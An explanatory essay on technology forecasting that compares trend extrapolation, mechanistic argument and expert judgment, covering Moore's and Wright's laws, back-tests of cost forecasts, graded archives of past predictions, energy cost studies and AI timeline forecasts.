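# When trend extrapolation, mechanistic argument and expert judgment disagree about technology

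## The three kinds of evidence and how they can disagree

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost and when it will arrive. People did this informally for decades before it became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter to its armed forces. A committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed technological prospects for the Army Air Forces in 1945, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, later developed formal ways of questioning experts. Companies adopted the practice in the 1960s and 1970s.

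The US National Academies' survey *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* sorts forecasting methods into judgment, extrapolation, models and scenarios. Scenarios describe possible futures and rarely give a numerical forecast. The other three do, and they correspond to expert judgment, trend extrapolation and mechanistic argument. A forecaster who uses all three will often get different answers.

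### Three forecasts of one price

Suppose battery packs for electric cars cost $100 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and a carmaker wants to know the price in five years.

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending its past rate of change, with an error range based on past variation. For example, if the price of a battery has fallen by 10 percent a year for a decade and is now $100, extrapolation puts it at $59 in five years, without requiring any knowledge of how the battery works.

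A mechanistic argument derives the forecast from how the technology works. If a battery needs $70 worth of metal per kilowatt-hour of storage, a maker who charges $59 per kilowatt-hour loses money on every pack, however steadily prices have fallen, until the metal gets cheaper or someone finds a chemistry that needs less of it.

Expert judgment is a forecast by people who know the field, whether or not they can state a model behind it. Ten battery engineers answer the carmaker's question, and their median forecast is $75. One has heard that a supplier is closing two plants. Another thinks the easy savings are gone but can't be more exact.

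Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from people. The classic example is RAND's Delphi method. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and give their reasons, an organiser sends round a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds until the median settles. Anonymity keeps the most outspoken expert from setting the group's answer, but some researchers cited by the National Academies say the push towards consensus can suppress useful dissent.

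### Limits, feasibility and rates

The price cannot fall below the $70 cost of the metal. Such a limit argument doesn't show when the price will reach that floor, and it holds only for the design it describes. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind AI predictions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off but argues that a successor then takes over, so the overall curve keeps climbing. Someone who believes this will read a limit as a forecast that another technology will take over.

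A feasibility argument, by contrast, is that somebody may build a technology because nothing forbids it. This doesn't give a date either; estimating one also requires a trend. Fisher and Severini point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technologically feasible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

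Only a rate argument, which specifies what drives progress and how fast it works, can produce a date by itself. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress, for example, AI systems take over part of AI research, which speeds up the research and so improves the systems. The model's output depends mostly on the assumed speed and ceiling of this automation, and both are highly uncertain, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and the human authors checked. The usual weakness of rate arguments is that the structure may be sound but the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured.

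### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two formulas account for much of the work on technological trends. Gordon Moore's original observation concerned computer chips. In the general form that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

y = B · e^(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is the time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. For the invented battery, B is 100, and a fall of 10 percent a year makes m about 0.105. After five years, y = 100 · e^(−0.527), which is the same $59 as before.

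Wright's law puts production in the place of time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright observed that the labour cost of building a plane fell by the same proportion each time the total number built doubled. As a formula:

y = B · x^(−w)

Now x is cumulative production, B the cost of the first unit and w the strength of the effect. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, equals 1 − 2^(−w). Engineers still use this conversion. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to reactor parts that nobody has yet mass-produced. If w is 0.322, the learning rate is 20 percent, so a product that costs $100 when makers have built a million will cost $80 at two million, $64 at four million and about $51 at eight million.

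Twenty percent is also the rule of thumb that dates back to Wright's paper, but Phenomenal World's *Learning Curves* (2023), an essay on offshore wind and technology forecasting, gives reasons not to rely on it. Nuclear plant construction costs rose as cumulative capacity grew in the United States, Japan and West Germany from the 1970s to the early 1990s.

The two laws give a government opposite advice. Under Moore's law it can wait for cheap batteries. Under Wright's law somebody has to build the expensive ones first, and a subsidy brings the cheap ones forward. One would like the data to decide, and mostly they can't. Suppose cumulative production itself grows exponentially, x = A · e^(gt). Put that into Wright's formula and the result is

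y = B · A^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg. Any series of costs that fits one law then fits the other equally well. The researcher Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the relation held closely across 62 technologies. Solar panels show how closely. From 41 years of data, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w at 0.380 and the growth rate of cumulative production at 0.318. The product is 0.121. The rate of cost decline that they measured directly, without looking at production at all, was also 0.121.

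Cumulative production grows fairly steadily even in industries with booms and slumps, because it is a running total and one bad year changes it little. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the yearly growth rate of magnesium output had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for cumulative output.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. If the growth of cumulative solar production halved from now on, the price in ten years would be about 30 percent of today's under Moore's law and about 55 percent under Wright's law. American military production in the Second World War provides a large test of the two laws. Production rose sharply and then fell, and the army's orders depended far more on the war than on price, so researchers at INET Oxford, an economics institute, could separate the effect of experience from that of time. *Can Stimulating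 Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) reports that the two mattered roughly equally, so neither law fully explains the change in costs on its own.

### How the kinds mix

Real forecasts usually mix these kinds of evidence. The battery engineers have all seen the price chart, so their $75 forecast is partly an extrapolation that they have adjusted using their own judgment. The chart also depends on judgment, because the forecaster has to choose an indicator, which is the quantity to measure and extrapolate. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and no single number captures its performance. Nagy and colleagues chose cost per unit because it suits many different technologies, but they conceded that the unit itself changes. For example, a transistor inside a modern chip is not the same product as the separate component of earlier decades.

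Expectations can even sustain a trend. The American semiconductor industry based its planning on Moore's law, and Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company believed it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

Wright's law can be used as a trend extrapolation or as a rate argument. Treating it as a regularity in the data is extrapolation, but it becomes a rate argument if one thinks that workers and engineers learn by making things and that this learning lowers the cost. Economists have long objected to this causal reading. Economies of scale or a firm's power over its suppliers might explain the lower costs instead, or causation might run the other way, with falling prices raising demand and therefore production.

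Some AI forecasts deliberately combine these kinds of evidence. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* starts with a mechanistic estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, then extends trends in computing to project when AI developers could match it. A fair way to classify such a model is by the input that changes its forecast most. Here, modest changes to the biological estimates shift the date by decades, so the forecast is mainly mechanistic.

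The mixing also makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks, because experts and prediction-market traders read the same charts and models. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI, and they count the consistency across "independent methods" as a stronger signal. But elsewhere in the same review they warn that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can give them the same errors.

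### Where disagreements come from

Often the forecasters are predicting the dates of different events. The target event is the one a forecaster wants to date, and an indicator may track it well or badly. For example, battery price is an indicator for the target event of electric cars outselling petrol cars, which also depends on chargers, taxes and buyers' tastes. The historian Henry Adams gave an extreme example in the 1900s. He started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to a law for technology and then for thought itself, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

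AI forecasts have a milder form of the same problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which makes it a later event. In another, they list the gap as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed the answer. If the wording caused the gap, the researchers contradicted themselves, and defining the target events more carefully won't reconcile the two dates. Still, distinguishing between capability, deployment and social effect resolves some disagreements. For example, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects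 no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

Forecasters may also be working from different data. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. A forecaster who had surveyed those programmers would have started from a speedup, and one who had timed them would have started from a slowdown. The tools have improved a great deal since. AI companies also have the best records of how much AI speeds up their own research, and outside forecasters don't have access to them.

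People may also disagree about whether a trend has undergone a structural break, a lasting change in its rate that makes the earlier data misleading. These disputes last because it takes years to distinguish a break from chance variation. Suppose each year's change in the price of solar panels is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Under Lafond and colleagues' estimates, the price would then rise in about one year out of five even if the trend had not changed, and the chance of no net fall over three years would be about one in twelve.

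Two cases from energy show how hard it is to judge whether a trend will continue. Solar costs rose for a while before 2013, industry experts called it a passing effect of material prices, and the decline resumed. Wind turbines had become nearly 40 percent cheaper in the six years to 2019, and offshore developers in the United States agreed to sell at prices that made sense only if costs kept falling. But the fall did not continue. Construction costs in Europe, the most mature market, had shown no clear trend since about 2018, and in 2023 developers cancelled more than 7 gigawatts of planned capacity. Phenomenal World argues that experience curves suit routine factory production better than huge projects that crews must fit to each site. That is a good mechanistic reason to expect solar and offshore wind to differ, though it is much easier to see afterwards.

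Finally, forecasters can agree on a median and still disagree about the range. Suppose two forecasters give 2040 as the median date for some event, but one gives an 80 percent range of 2036 to 2045 and the other 2029 to 2080, each leaving 10 percent on either side. For someone deciding whether to prepare by 2030, the first forecast suggests little need, while the second implies a risk of more than one in ten. Trend methods can derive such ranges from historical data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats Moore's law as a random walk with drift, so the range widens with the horizon.

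Some disagreement remains after this sorting. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about AI. Fisher and Severini think this stems from different philosophical beliefs about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what shape technological change takes over the long run. They base this on a reading of what prominent forecasters have written, which establishes that these assumptions are present but not how many years each one adds to or takes off a forecast.

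### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the battery price in five years turns out to be $72. The simplest way to score each forecast is by the error of its median, which for costs is best measured as a ratio. Nagy and colleagues use the logarithm of that ratio, so that a forecast of double the actual cost and a forecast of half of it count as equally bad. The engineers' forecast scores better here, because $72 is 4 percent below their $75 and 22 percent above the trend's $59.

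But a forecast should also come with a range, which can be checked against the outcome. Say the trend gave an 80 percent range of $45 to $78, while the engineers confidently gave $73 to $80. The outcome was within the trend's range but below the engineers' range. The metal argument's floor of $70 was also correct, but there was no median to score.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Over many forecasts, for example, 80 percent ranges should contain the outcome about 80 percent of the time. One outcome isn't enough to judge this, and even a short record can mislead. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 80 percent ranges for ten independent forecasts will capture six or fewer outcomes about one time in eight. High coverage isn't enough either, since anyone can achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful. Lafond and colleagues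 apply a stricter test by checking where in the forecast distribution each outcome fell. If the method is calibrated, those positions are spread evenly from bottom to top.

The information available to the forecaster also matters. Moore's law relates cost to the date, while Wright's law relates it to the level of production. When researchers test Wright's law on old data, they usually use the production figures that followed, which nobody could have known at the time.

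The National Academies prefer to judge a forecast by whether it led to a better decision. That standard suits the person who paid for the forecast, but it is little help in deciding which kind of evidence to trust, because a wrong forecast can prompt a sensible precaution.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The term comes from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, who defined it this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His definition specifies the effect and leaves open what sort of system causes it. Older terms such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" describe the system itself, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that they imply systems deserve concern mainly when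 they are human-like or sufficiently general. Forecasters who want something to measure often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, though this indicator does not correspond exactly to the transition Karnofsky described.

No such transition has happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting when one will. Open Philanthropy, the funder where Karnofsky worked, put the chance of transformative AI between 2016 and 2036 at 10 percent or more. That forecast is only halfway to its deadline. Even in 2036 it will be hard to grade, because a 10 percent forecast is compatible with either outcome, and measuring calibration requires many events, while this one can happen only once. Forecasters can test the same methods on technologies whose outcomes are known and on AI questions with short deadlines. How far skill on those questions carries over to an unprecedented event is itself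 a matter of judgment, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

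## Back-tests and graded archives of past forecasts

Researchers test technology forecasts against past outcomes in two main ways. In a back-test, they apply a fixed rule to data up to some past date and score it on what followed. With an archive, they collect forecasts that people published at the time and grade them once their dates have passed. Back-tests suit trend extrapolation because a computer can make thousands of forecasts by the same rule. Experts can only be judged from archives, because nobody who already knows how the 1990s turned out can make an honest forecast of them.

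### Running trends forward from the past

Farmer and Lafond back-tested 53 technologies, among them transistors, solar panels, polyester and Japanese beer. They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y is the log of the cost, μ is the average change in y per year (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and n is that year's shock, a random draw whose standard deviation, K, is larger for technologies with more erratic costs.

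The usual alternative is to fit a straight line through the log costs. This treats every departure from the line as temporary, so a forecaster who sees the price jump above the line expects it to come back. In a random walk the jump is permanent, so if a shortage raises the price by 20 percent this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 20 percent too, and progress resumes from there. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short horizons. Nagy and colleagues had used fitted lines in their earlier test on nearly the same data.

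The forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Over a horizon of τ years, τ new shocks pile up, which puts τK² into the variance of the forecast error. The estimate of μ will also be somewhat wrong. It has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which puts in another τ²K²/m. The variance of the error in log cost is therefore

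K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ² term, which is the variance from misjudging the trend, starts smaller than the variance from future shocks but exceeds it once the forecast horizon is longer than the record behind it. A 20-year forecast based on five past annual changes has four times as much variance from misjudging the trend as from future shocks.

Suppose the log cost of some technology has fallen by 0.10 a year, K is 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 past yearly changes and wants the cost in ten years. The log cost should fall by 1.0, so the central forecast is e^(−1), or 37 percent of today's cost. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or about 0.34, and its square root is 0.58. Because K is itself an estimate, a 95 percent range extends about 2.1 of these standard deviations either way, from roughly 11 percent to 120 percent of today's cost. Even after two decades of fairly steady improvement, the range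 includes the possibility of no improvement in the next ten years.

Real shocks also come in runs. A shortage that lifts the price this year often lifts it again next year, and a yearly figure that averages prices within the year will smear one shock over two years anyway. To capture this autocorrelation, Farmer and Lafond let each year's change include the new shock plus a fraction θ of the previous year's, so that a shock ends up moving the cost by 1 + θ times its original size. For long horizons and long records, Lafond and colleagues give a simple approximation, which is to multiply the variance by

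(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond settled on a θ of 0.63, which makes this factor about 1.9. Their full formula widens the range in the example to roughly 7 to 190 percent of today's cost, and raises the chance that the technology will cost more in ten years than it does now from about 5 percent to about 11 percent.

They tested the formula by making forecasts from every possible past year, using only six years of data up to that point and forecasting every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K so that results from steady and volatile technologies could be pooled. The errors grew with the horizon about as fast as the formula predicts, and their distribution had roughly the right shape. When it ignored autocorrelation, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Beyond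 about 11 years, there were signs of bias, with actual progress slightly slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also tried longer records, up to 16 past changes, and the errors shrank roughly as they should if a technology's rate of progress stays constant. Keeping older data therefore improved the forecasts in this collection, whereas it would have misled forecasters if trends had often changed slope permanently. Farmer and Lafond accept that their data contain several clear structural breaks, but these weren't frequent or large enough to spoil the forecasts on average.

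Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic, which is a reason for caution when extrapolating a very fast trend. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly decline in log cost. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year would typically have a K of about 0.06, while one whose log cost falls by 0.50 a year would have a K of about 0.40.

The test deserves somewhat less weight because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they estimated θ directly from the technologies, the weighted average was 0.25, which made the ranges too narrow. Tuning a single number to more than six thousand forecasts leaves little room for overfitting, but the extra width may reflect trend breaks or anything else the model leaves out.

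The 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily and come mostly from long series, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Going by the lengths of the series, American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the forecasts, or a fifth. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough for a 20-year forecast, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts of that length. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating the whole data set many times to see how far chance could move the results, and they got similar results when they gave every technology equal weight. The evidence is still thin for forecasts 20 years ahead, though it is good for those five or ten years ahead.

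### Moore's law against Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 51 technologies to compare Moore's law with Wright's law, and found little difference between them. When Moore's law forecast too low a cost, Wright's law nearly always did too, by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate overall, and its advantage was a little larger at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

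This test, too, gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A near tie under these conditions is weak evidence that Wright's law is a good way to forecast prices.

The steady growth of cumulative production explains most of the tie, and the error formula shows how little Wright's law can gain. In it the τ²/m term is multiplied by

r_f² / (s² + r_p²)

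where r_p and r_f are the average growth rates of cumulative production in the past and over the forecast period, and s is the standard deviation of past growth. If growth never varied, s would be zero, and with the same growth continuing the fraction would be 1, which is Moore's law again. Variation helps because a forecaster can't tell experience from the calendar until production speeds up or slows down. For solar panels, one of the more variable cases, the fraction is about 0.85. Put into the worked example above, it reduces the typical error by less than 3 percent.

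Nagy and colleagues had already found the two laws roughly tied for first place among several formulas. On short series, formulas with more parameters often did worse because there was too little data to estimate the extra parameters. By contrast, Stephan Alberth found Wright's law far superior in 2008, but he measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production instead of years, so his test isn't directly comparable with these.

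### Grading forecasts that people published

These back-tests include no expert forecasts, so they can't show whether extrapolating a trend is more accurate than asking a panel of engineers. To find out, the US Defense Department funded a project that graded old forecasts and sorted them by method. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for nine attributes of the forecasts, including method, the technology concerned and the length of the horizon. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

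New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the project's first round verified 310 forecasts. For a 2012 extension, a team under the analyst Carie Mullins extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 university, company and government documents. It judged 2,092 of them specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Forecasts from numerical trends again did better than those from opinion. Only six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess.

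Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was therefore right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of those 11 or more years ahead. The longer forecasts did much worse even though the window widens with the horizon, so that a 20-year forecast had a 12-year window.

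Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and trends at predicting when. Experts produced the largest number of forecasts whose events had happened, early or late, while quantitative methods were the most accurate about dates. Taken at face value, this suggests favoring the trend when it and a panel of experts give different dates for something both expect, and favoring the experts when they doubt that it will happen at all.

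The rule deserves caution, though, because forecasters can only extrapolate a trend in a field that has one. Computing has produced decades of clean data, and forecasts about computers and robots were also the most accurate in the archive. Extrapolation may therefore look better partly because it was used on subjects that were easier to forecast. The archive can't separate the effect of the method from that of the subject, since nobody assigned methods to questions at random. Mullins's team also couldn't predict a forecast's accuracy from the attributes it had recorded, so luck or unrecorded factors mattered a good deal.

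### How the grading rule changes the score

A 1972 forecast said that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists it as an example of a forecast precise enough to grade. The concentration was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was therefore false as stated, though its estimate of the level in 2000 was about 3 percent too high. Its date was about five years early on a 28-year horizon, within the eight years that the 30 percent rule would have allowed.

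The choice of rule matters just as much for whole archives. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, drew 81 statements from five works from the 1990s that described warfare in about 2020: a news magazine article, a think-tank report, a scholar's book, the findings of an army project and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists at the US Army graded the statements from 0 to 1. They could keep to the fields they knew, so some statements got as few as four grades. The average grade was 0.76, compared with Fye and colleagues' 14 percent for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

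Much of this gap probably comes from the grading rules. Kott and Perconti counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020 and in any developed country, the system had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use even experimentally. A weapon that arrived in 1999 scored the same as one that arrived in 2019. They graded whether something would happen, while Fye and colleagues graded when. If experts are good at predicting whether a technology will arrive but poor at predicting when, scores of 76 percent for Kott and Perconti's archive and 14 percent for Fye and colleagues' are about what one would expect.

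The army graders, Kott and Perconti, were strict in some respects. Where a writer had said that a technology might be possible if research went well, they deleted the condition and graded the bare claim. But a high score also depends on how easy the forecasts were, and they had no baseline for comparison. "A mortar round will be precision guided" may not have been a daring prediction in 1999. Their 89 percent figure counts any statement that pointed to a promising direction of research, which is hardly a test. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, have since recommended such forecasts to NATO planners, with "76% or better" as the headline figure.

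Their more useful result is the difference between kinds of technology. Statements about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The second group had a small handicap because it included two pairs of contradictory forecasts, and at most one forecast in each pair could come true. In one pair, the first forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, and the second was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. The other pair was about electromagnetic guns. But two guaranteed misses among 43 statements don't explain a gap that large.

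In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. If "very likely" means about an 80 percent chance, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated in those two fields and badly overconfident in nearly all the others.

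Albright thinks the 1967 computing forecasts did so well because the trends toward cheaper and more powerful computers were already visible. Kott and Perconti consider the cause far from obvious. If Albright is right, the most accurate expert forecasts in these archives were largely trend extrapolation, and they shouldn't count as evidence for expert judgment as a rival method.

Mechanistic argument hardly appears as a separate category in these studies. The closest example is the book by the scholar Michael O'Hanlon in the army archive, which draws on his own analysis of the science behind each technology. He supplied 33 of the statements, more than any other source, and forecast that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available. It would be interesting to compare his accuracy with that of the others, but Kott and Perconti decided not to compare their forecasters, partly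 because it would be unfair to judge a novelist on accuracy and partly because they had removed O'Hanlon's discussions of uncertainty.

In 1981 an expert panel predicted that nine of 18 developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and that the other nine would not. Thirteen of the predictions were correct. Someone tossing a coin for each would do that well about one time in twenty, so the panel probably knew something, but 18 predictions in one field are weak evidence about expert judgment in general.

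### Two readings of the futurists

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the track record of futurists who write for the public. Holden Karnofsky judged it favourably in a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to collect and grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov's predictions did rather well and Heinlein's did badly. Karnofsky concluded that the futurists' record was no reason to dismiss long-range forecasts as hopeless, though he didn't claim that futurists could reliably see decades ahead.

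The programmer Dan Luu replied later that year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing them himself, and found that every one he graded had a poor record. Ray Kurzweil had marked 78 percent of his own predictions for 2009 as entirely correct, but Luu scored him below 10 percent. The forecasters who did badly tended to apply one big idea, often exponential progress, to everything, while those who did well knew a particular industry in depth and reasoned about its details.

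Neither sample can settle the question, because of how the forecasters were selected. Karnofsky's three writers are famous partly because some of their predictions came true, so his sample favors accurate forecasters. Luu's list would favor inaccurate ones if futurists become well known by saying astonishing things. Nobody on his list had a good record, so he had to find his accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison between methods. His finding about deep knowledge of an industry is therefore less well supported than his finding about the futurists.

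The two also differ over how generously to grade a loosely worded prediction. Luu's stricter approach is better, because a reader in 2022 who knows what the internet became will read it into many old forecasts. For example, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true on time if wide access means thousands of people, but decades late if it means billions. A grader who accepts any reasonable reading will count the forecast as a success, while one who requires a definite claim will exclude it.

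*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post by someone who had tracked down many old predictions, takes a position between the two. Its author's impression is that futurists who respected known physics judged quite well what would become feasible but often expected it too soon, whereas educated opinion at the time nearly always underestimated what was feasible. The claim that futurists judged feasibility well agrees with what Fye and colleagues found about experts. The claim that they expected things too soon does not, since Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Their documents came largely from institutions, though, and people who write about the future for a living may have more reason to predict early dates.

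### What never gets into the record

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These include crude oil, petrol, sugar, gas-fired power and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year over the 20 years in the data. It was reasonable to study only improving technologies, but they judged improvement from the whole record, which a forecaster partway through it would not have had. Their filter tends to remove the cases the method would forecast worst, where costs fell for six years and then stopped falling.

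They report that their basic results hold up when they leave various series out. That is reassuring about the data they have, but the check doesn't cover technologies that never entered the database, and these are likely to be the failures. A series needs at least seven years of costs to produce a single forecast in this test, so the test excludes a product that its makers abandoned after five. Lafond and colleagues warn that their series are a poor sample of technology in general because they come from experience curves that other researchers had published.

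About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and many of those series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They therefore end before the oil shock that began in 1973 and multiplied the price of the industry's main raw material. This timing probably makes trend extrapolation look more accurate than it would if the series continued through the shock.

Some flaws in the data make the method look less accurate than it is. For example, the cost series for televisions doesn't account for improvements in quality. Farmer and Lafond think cleaner data would make the forecasts more accurate, and they call their results a lower bound on what is possible. They are probably right about measurement noise, but cleaner data on the same surviving technologies wouldn't remove the selection bias.

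Published extrapolations are rarely tested even this much. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolated technological trends and found 5,498 articles. They rejected most as irrelevant and read 327 in full. Only 25 both described their methods and data clearly and scored their forecasts against data not used to fit the models. The untested extrapolations may be less accurate than the tested ones.

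Forecasts are also missing from the scores for other reasons. Mullins's team set aside 187 as too vague or incomplete to assess, and another 1,037 that it considered assessable were not in the verified group. The hit rates therefore cover less than half of the forecasts the team extracted. Kott and Perconti also left out statements such as "growing role of information", along with entire works that were too general. It isn't clear which way this biases the scores. People who give a date and a number may be more careful forecasters, in which case experts as a whole are less accurate than the scores suggest. But specific forecasts can also be wrong in more ways, so the scores may instead understate experts' accuracy.

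All of these archives record only what somebody predicted, so they leave out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. A panel that made only the ten safest predictions for the next 20 years could score 100 percent and miss everything important. Trend extrapolation is even more limited in this way, because it can't begin until there is something to measure.

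Selection bias is worse outside the archives. Open Philanthropy observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that look ridiculous. Newspapers celebrated Asimov's 1964 forecasts for 2014 when that year arrived, but Kott and Perconti knew of no quantitative assessment of them. A list of experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it is just as easy to compile and as uninformative, because nobody keeps a list of the experts whose similar claims were right.

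Open Philanthropy tried unsuccessfully to avoid these problems by commissioning Mullins to grade a new set of long-range forecasts in a study that appeared in 2018. It then advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the result. The study had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. Open Philanthropy was also unconvinced by the study's model of a random guesser and by the one Fye and colleagues had used. Hardly any of the forecasters had said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

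These complaints are fair, but they weaken some findings more than others. Vagueness and missing probabilities make it nearly meaningless to say that experts are 76 percent or 14 percent accurate. They have less effect on comparisons within one archive graded by one rule, such as short horizons against long ones or computing against everything else, and computing forecasts were more accurate in three separate archives with different graders. The comparison between methods is weaker, because the people who extrapolated and the people who relied on judgment were mostly answering different questions. To find out which to believe, both would have to forecast the same quantity from the same date.

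## Energy costs forecast by experts and by trend models

Energy researchers have come closest to testing expert judgment directly against trend extrapolation. Planners need to know what solar panels and reactors will cost decades ahead, so researchers have both surveyed experts and extrapolated prices, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked both kinds of forecast against actual costs in 2019.

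### Six technologies in 2019

The expert forecasts came from elicitations that research groups ran between 2007 and 2016. Meng and colleagues compared them with four trend models, which extrapolated costs using Moore's law or Wright's law from various starting years. They gathered data on 32 energy technologies, but only six had both an expert forecast and an observed cost to check it against.

Each forecast had a range from its 5th to its 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. The trend models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian climate research centre CMCC that includes comments from the researchers. The models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods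 underestimated progress for five of the six, with medians above the real cost.

The trend models may have done better partly because their ranges were wider. When Meng and colleagues made new forecasts of ten technologies for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Trend models base the width of their ranges on the size of past surprises, whereas experts have to imagine possible surprises. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence* (2016) calls overconfidence a persistent problem in surveys of experts. But wider ranges can't explain why the models' medians were also more accurate.

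The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases. They compared forecasts for few technologies, over ten years at most, and some of the experts' forecast ranges contained the actual cost. The shared pessimism could also be partly luck. If a method's medians were equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that at least five out of six were too high.

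That calculation also assumes the six cases were independent, which they weren't. Meng and colleagues think the shared error probably came from a structural change across the whole energy sector, as policies, markets and public attitudes shifted together. The comparison is therefore decent evidence about clean energy in the 2010s but much weaker evidence about technology in general.

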